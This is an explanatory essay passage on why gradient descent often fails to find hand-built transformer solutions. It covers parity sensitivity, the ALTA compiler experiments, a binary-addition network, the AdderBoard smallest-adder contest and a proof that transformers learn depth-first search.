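They prove that for a network with outputs of +1 and −1, as inputs grow longer, this quantity is at least as_n/n minus a term that is small for wide networks, where as_n is the average sensitivity. For parity the bound is close to 1, however small Δ is. A network that output 0 for every string would have a squared error of exactly 1, so on long enough strings even a tiny random change does about as much damage as replacing every output with 0.

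Gradient descent would have to find a solution that even small changes to the weights would break. The result also explains why a network that learns parity on short strings usually fails on longer ones. Even if its weights are very close to a setting that works at every length, the remaining error makes the network fail once the string is long enough.

Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of length 4 to 30. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but for less sensitive functions it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly rose. At length 25, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero.

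Some of the networks in these runs did learn parity at those lengths, so the explanation has limits. The theorem concerns very long inputs and describes the shape of the loss, not how training proceeds. It also covers only encoders, in which every position can attend to every other.

Altabaa and colleagues trained causal transformers, in which each position attends only to earlier ones, and these failed on much shorter inputs. With strings of eight bits and 65,536 training examples, accuracy on the training data was between 49.7% and 59.1%. Only 256 such strings exist, so a lookup table would have been enough. They suspect that sensitivity is closest to the right explanation. But a theorem about the limit of long strings can't explain a failure at eight bits, and Hahn and Rofin's encoders could fit strings of similar length.

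Parity becomes easy to learn if the network can write down the running answer after each bit. Each new answer depends only on the previous one and the next bit, so the sensitivity of each step stays bounded however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin found little sharpness in such networks even at lengths of about 300.

### Easier solutions that fit the same data

A third reason training can miss a construction is that it finds a different solution first. Parity, for example, can be computed by a simple finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. The parity automaton has two states, odd and even, and switches between them whenever it reads a 1. A transformer that copied it step by step would need about one layer per symbol.

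A network can also compute parity in fewer sequential steps. It can find the parity of each pair of bits, then of each group of four, then of eight, so eight bits take three rounds. It can also count all the 1s with one attention head and look up whether the total is odd. Altabaa and colleagues credit Liu and colleagues with showing that shallow transformers can simulate automata through shortcuts of this general kind. The pairing method is exact, but a lookup table for the count covers only totals that occurred in training.

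The blog post *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* describes a trained network whose solution its author had not expected. The network had to add two 8-bit binary numbers, dropping any carry out of the highest place. The author had in mind the standard hardware circuit, in which logic gates add one pair of bits and pass a carry to the next pair. Since a carry can pass through all eight places, this seemed to require about eight layers.

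A network with three layers and 422 weights and biases learned to add two binary numbers perfectly. In its first layer, the weights on the bits roughly double from one place to the next, and matching bits of the two numbers usually have the same weight. For example, if the bits are 0 and 1 and the weights are 1, 2 and 4, then 011 contributes 3 and 001 contributes 1, so the neuron receives 4. The neuron has added the numbers before applying its activation function, much as a digital-to-analogue converter turns bits into a voltage.

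What remains is to turn the total back into bits. The last bit of a total alternates with every step, the next one with every second step, and so on, so each output bit is a square wave of the total. The first-layer neurons produced smooth waves with suitable periods, and the later layers combined them and flattened their tops. No carry appears anywhere. (Dropping the final carry makes this addition modulo 256, so it is perhaps less surprising that waves turn up again.)

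This is only one network, and its design helped. The first layer used an activation function the author invented, shaped roughly like one period of a sine wave. The author also rounded weights towards simple values during training to make them readable. An ordinary sine function led to much the same solution, but the post doesn't report whether ReLU would.

The analogue method fits the training task at least as well as the carry circuit and is shallower, but it scales badly. One neuron has to distinguish every possible total, and there are 511 of these for 8-bit numbers and about 37 billion billion for 64-bit numbers. The carry circuit handles longer numbers by repeating the same gates. This gives it no advantage in training, because every example uses 8-bit numbers.

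### Separating failures of expression from failures of learning

When a trained network fails on new inputs, it is often unclear which premise was wrong. Shaw and colleagues designed the ALTA compiler partly to find out. Its programs can loop because the compiled transformer applies the same layer repeatedly. Each rule in a program specifies what that layer should write when certain variables have certain values.

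Three hand-written programs compute parity. Two of them go through the string one position at a time. Given 1, 0, 1, each position starts with its own bit. In the first pass, the second position combines its 0 with the 1 on its left and gets 1. In the second pass, the third position combines its 1 with that result and gets 0, the answer. One version finds the position on the left by its number, the other by its relative distance. The third program counts the 1s and looks up the parity of the total, in a single layer.

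All three compiled networks are correct on every string that Shaw and colleagues tested, so if a trained network fails, the reason can't be that its architecture is unable to represent a solution. To give training much more help, they next ran each program on the training strings and recorded every variable before and after each layer. They then trained the feed-forward weights to reproduce those steps and kept the compiled weights for everything else. The training strings had up to 20 bits, and the test strings had 21 to 40.

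| Program | Layers needed | Result of training on the program's steps |
|---|---|---|
| One position at a time, by number | Grows with length | Fails beyond 20 bits |
| One position at a time, by relative distance | Grows with length | Works at every length tested |
| Count, then look up | One | Works on longer strings, but only with up to 20 ones |

Shaw and colleagues could predict these results without training any networks. They removed from each program every rule, and every condition within a rule, that made no difference on the training strings. The counting program, for example, has a rule for each possible total, and they removed the rule for 21 because no training string needs it. The reduced programs behaved like the trained networks.

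They also prove a result that bears on the second premise. The compiled feed-forward weights are a local minimum of a regularized loss for reproducing the program's steps if and only if nothing can be removed, at least when one weight changes at a time. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach this minimum.

When trained on strings and answers alone, without the recorded steps, every transformer variant behaved like the counting program, with some success on longer strings and none on strings with more 1s than it had seen. This shortcut-like behaviour appeared even in variants with enough repeated layers to run the position-by-position method, although that method's feed-forward rules can be learned from the same strings when training shows the steps. The comparison uses only outputs, so the networks might not count the way the program does.

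The result is also evidence against the idea that transformers tend to learn programs with few rules. With unnecessary parts removed, the relative-distance program has 7 rules and the counting program has 31, yet the transformers did not learn the relative-distance program. In this case, the program that needs the fewest layers is the better match for what they learned. The conjecture that short RASP programs predict generalization is similar, but it uses a different measure of length.

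Results were similar on SCAN, a benchmark that requires translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The test commands combine familiar words in new ways. Shaw and colleagues wrote a program that parses each command and then reads the actions off the parse tree. The program solves every example, even when limited to the rules needed for the training commands, and it takes up to 512 transformer layers. They also trained ordinary transformers with as many as 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers, but all of them generalized poorly.

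In experiments by Altabaa and colleagues, fuller supervision also made one task learnable. The task was to tell whether a graph contains a given edge, which takes a single lookup. Their transformers failed to learn it when training scored only the final answer, but succeeded when training scored an answer for every edge.

### Ten-digit addition with as few weights as possible

AdderBoard is a public contest to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. Its organizer, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, keeps one ranking for hand-coded weights and another for weights learned by a general-purpose training algorithm. An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right and produce each answer one token at a time, with decoding code that contains nothing specific to addition.

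The contest began when Papailiopoulos gave two AI coding agents the same request. Claude Code returned a trained transformer with 6,080 parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers), and Codex returned one with 1,644. In the mid-April 2026 standings, the smallest trained entry had 62 parameters and the smallest hand-coded entry had 10. Both of these entries were correct on every test sum. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026) had reported a trained network with 57 parameters in March, but the standings did not include it.

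It would be easy to read 62 against 10 as the price of learning. The counting rules make this doubtful. A parameter that the network uses in several places counts once, and a position code given by a fixed formula counts as nothing. The 57-parameter network takes advantage of both rules:

| Part of the network | Numbers in use | Parameters counted |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors for the ten digits, spaced evenly along an arc | 20 | 3 |
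| One matrix used in attention, in the feed-forward layer and for the output | 30 | 10 |
| Constants in the position formula | 4 | 0 |
| Two special position vectors fixed at zero | 6 | 0 |

The position formula shows how a parameter count can leave out knowledge built into a model's design. An earlier version with 74 parameters learned its position constants, including an amplitude of 3.56 and a slope of 0.17. Zarechnev and Claude saw that the trained values were close to a standard pattern and fixed the amplitude at 3.5 and the slope at 0.15. Training no longer has to find these numbers, but only because an earlier training run and a designer had already found similar ones.

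The researchers made several other parameter reductions in the same way. In the 74-parameter network, one row of a matrix had shrunk almost to zero, so they removed it. Training and engineering both shaped the final design, even though every counted parameter started from a random value.

The parameter count also doesn't measure numerical precision. Two of the hand-coded entries rely on 64-bit arithmetic, and an engineer can set one parameter precisely enough to do what a trained network might use several parameters to do. Description length, as in the LSTM example, would include the digits needed to specify each parameter.

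A curriculum, meaning a planned order or mixture of training examples, adds no parameters but can determine whether a small network learns at all. Long carries are rare in random ten-digit sums. A carry starts in the last place and passes through all the others with probability 0.45 × 10⁻⁹, because the two numbers' last digits must add up to at least 10 and the other nine pairs to exactly 9. Zarechnev and Claude filled most of the early training with sums that carry a lot, then reduced their share on a fixed schedule. All three random seeds succeeded with 74 parameters. With a weaker mixture and a schedule that reacted to accuracy, only about one seed in ten had succeeded with 75 parameters.

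They put the overhead of training at 1.43 times, dividing the 57 parameters of a trained network by the 40 of a hand-coded one. Against the 10-parameter hand-coded entry, the ratio is 5.7. Both ratios compare the best results anyone had managed by a given date, so neither is a property of gradient descent. Contestants had once reported a sharp drop in accuracy below about 800 parameters, which must have looked like a limit on training, but trained networks less than a tenth of that size later passed the test.

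The failures also varied between versions. Sharing one set of normalization weights across the network failed in a version with 170 parameters but worked in the version with 74. So a report that training can't find a certain kind of solution may hold only for the model size and training recipe tested.

The gap is informative because many people with strong incentives to shrink both kinds of network made much smaller ones when they could set the weights themselves. A sharper test would train the 10-parameter architecture many times from random starting values and count how often it reaches a correct solution. The rankings don't measure this because they compare different architectures.

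They also don't show whether trained and hand-coded adders use the same method. If the answer's last digit comes first, as in *MicroAdder*, the network can work out each carry from the previous column's two digits, x and y, and the digit it wrote there, z. If the column produced a carry, x + y − z is 9 or 10, as with 7 + 5 and a written 2, which gives 10. Otherwise it is 0 or −1, so a single threshold would be enough to detect the carry.

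Zarechnev and Claude give two descriptions of the trained network that are hard to reconcile. In one passage, the network works out carries by looking ahead through the input digits, and in another it passes them along through the digits already written. An interchange intervention on the written digits could show which description is correct. If changing a written digit z changes the next digit as the formula predicts, the network uses the second method.

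### When training provably finds the construction

In a few cases, mathematicians have proved that gradient descent reaches a hand-built construction. The regression results described earlier are examples. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves it for depth-first search, a standard way to find a path through a network of one-way links.

The search moves from the current node to any linked node it has not visited. If there is none, it goes back to the node it came from. Suppose the links are 1→2, 1→3 and 3→4, and the search starts at 1 and looks for 4. It might go to 2, find a dead end, return to 1, go to 3 and reach 4. The transformer receives the list of links and writes these moves one at a time.

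Ma and Sojoudi's construction has two layers. The first copies information from each token to the next, so that every link's endpoint also records where the link starts. The second layer has two heads. The forward head gives a score of about c₁ to each node that the current node links to, and subtracts that score for nodes already in the written path. The backtracking head gives a lower score of about c₂ to the node from which the search first reached the current node. At the dead end in the example, there is no unvisited node to move to, so node 1 has the highest score, c₂, and the search returns to it. From node 1, node 2 has a score near zero and node 3 has c₁, so the search goes to node 3.

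They prove that gradient descent with infinitely small steps leads to this behaviour on every directed graph with the same number of nodes, N. With enough training, the error on any valid search falls at least as fast as t^(−(N−1)/N), where t is the training time. For 16 nodes, the exponent is about −0.94.

The proof needs a good deal of help from its setting:

- The first layer is fixed, and so are the second layer's value and output matrices. Training changes only the matrices that determine where the two heads attend.
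- All the training data come from one graph, in which a central node has several dead ends, and from every possible renumbering of its nodes.
- Each training example shows the correct next move, including the returns from dead ends.
- The trainable weights start very small, in a pattern that treats all nodes alike and already leans slightly towards matching a node with itself.

The renumbering makes the mathematics tractable. No node number is special in the data, so none becomes special in the weights. Each of the four trainable matrices therefore has one value along its diagonal and another everywhere else, and eight numbers describe the whole training process. The numbers that drive the forward head grow as 2 log t, while those that drive the backtracking head grow as log t, so the network learns to prefer a new node whenever there is one.

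Training therefore only has to discover where two heads should look, since the rest of the circuit is already in place. This is much less than learning depth-first search with every weight free. That difference explains how Ma and Sojoudi's result is compatible with the failures that Altabaa and colleagues saw on graphs, where transformers could not learn to tell whether one node is reachable from another, even with eight nodes. But those transformers had to answer in a single pass, and their training data did not show them how to search.

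The starting pattern can determine whether the backtracking head becomes active. If all the entries of each matrix start equal, training begins exactly at a kink in the ReLU function, where the gradient is undefined. Under the usual software convention for that point, the head would never become active in exact arithmetic.

The perfect symmetry of the data seems less critical. In an experiment with 16 nodes, Ma and Sojoudi used 128 random renumberings at each step instead of the average over all possible renumberings. The weights moved far from the symmetric pattern early in training, then returned almost exactly to it, with values close to the theoretical ones.
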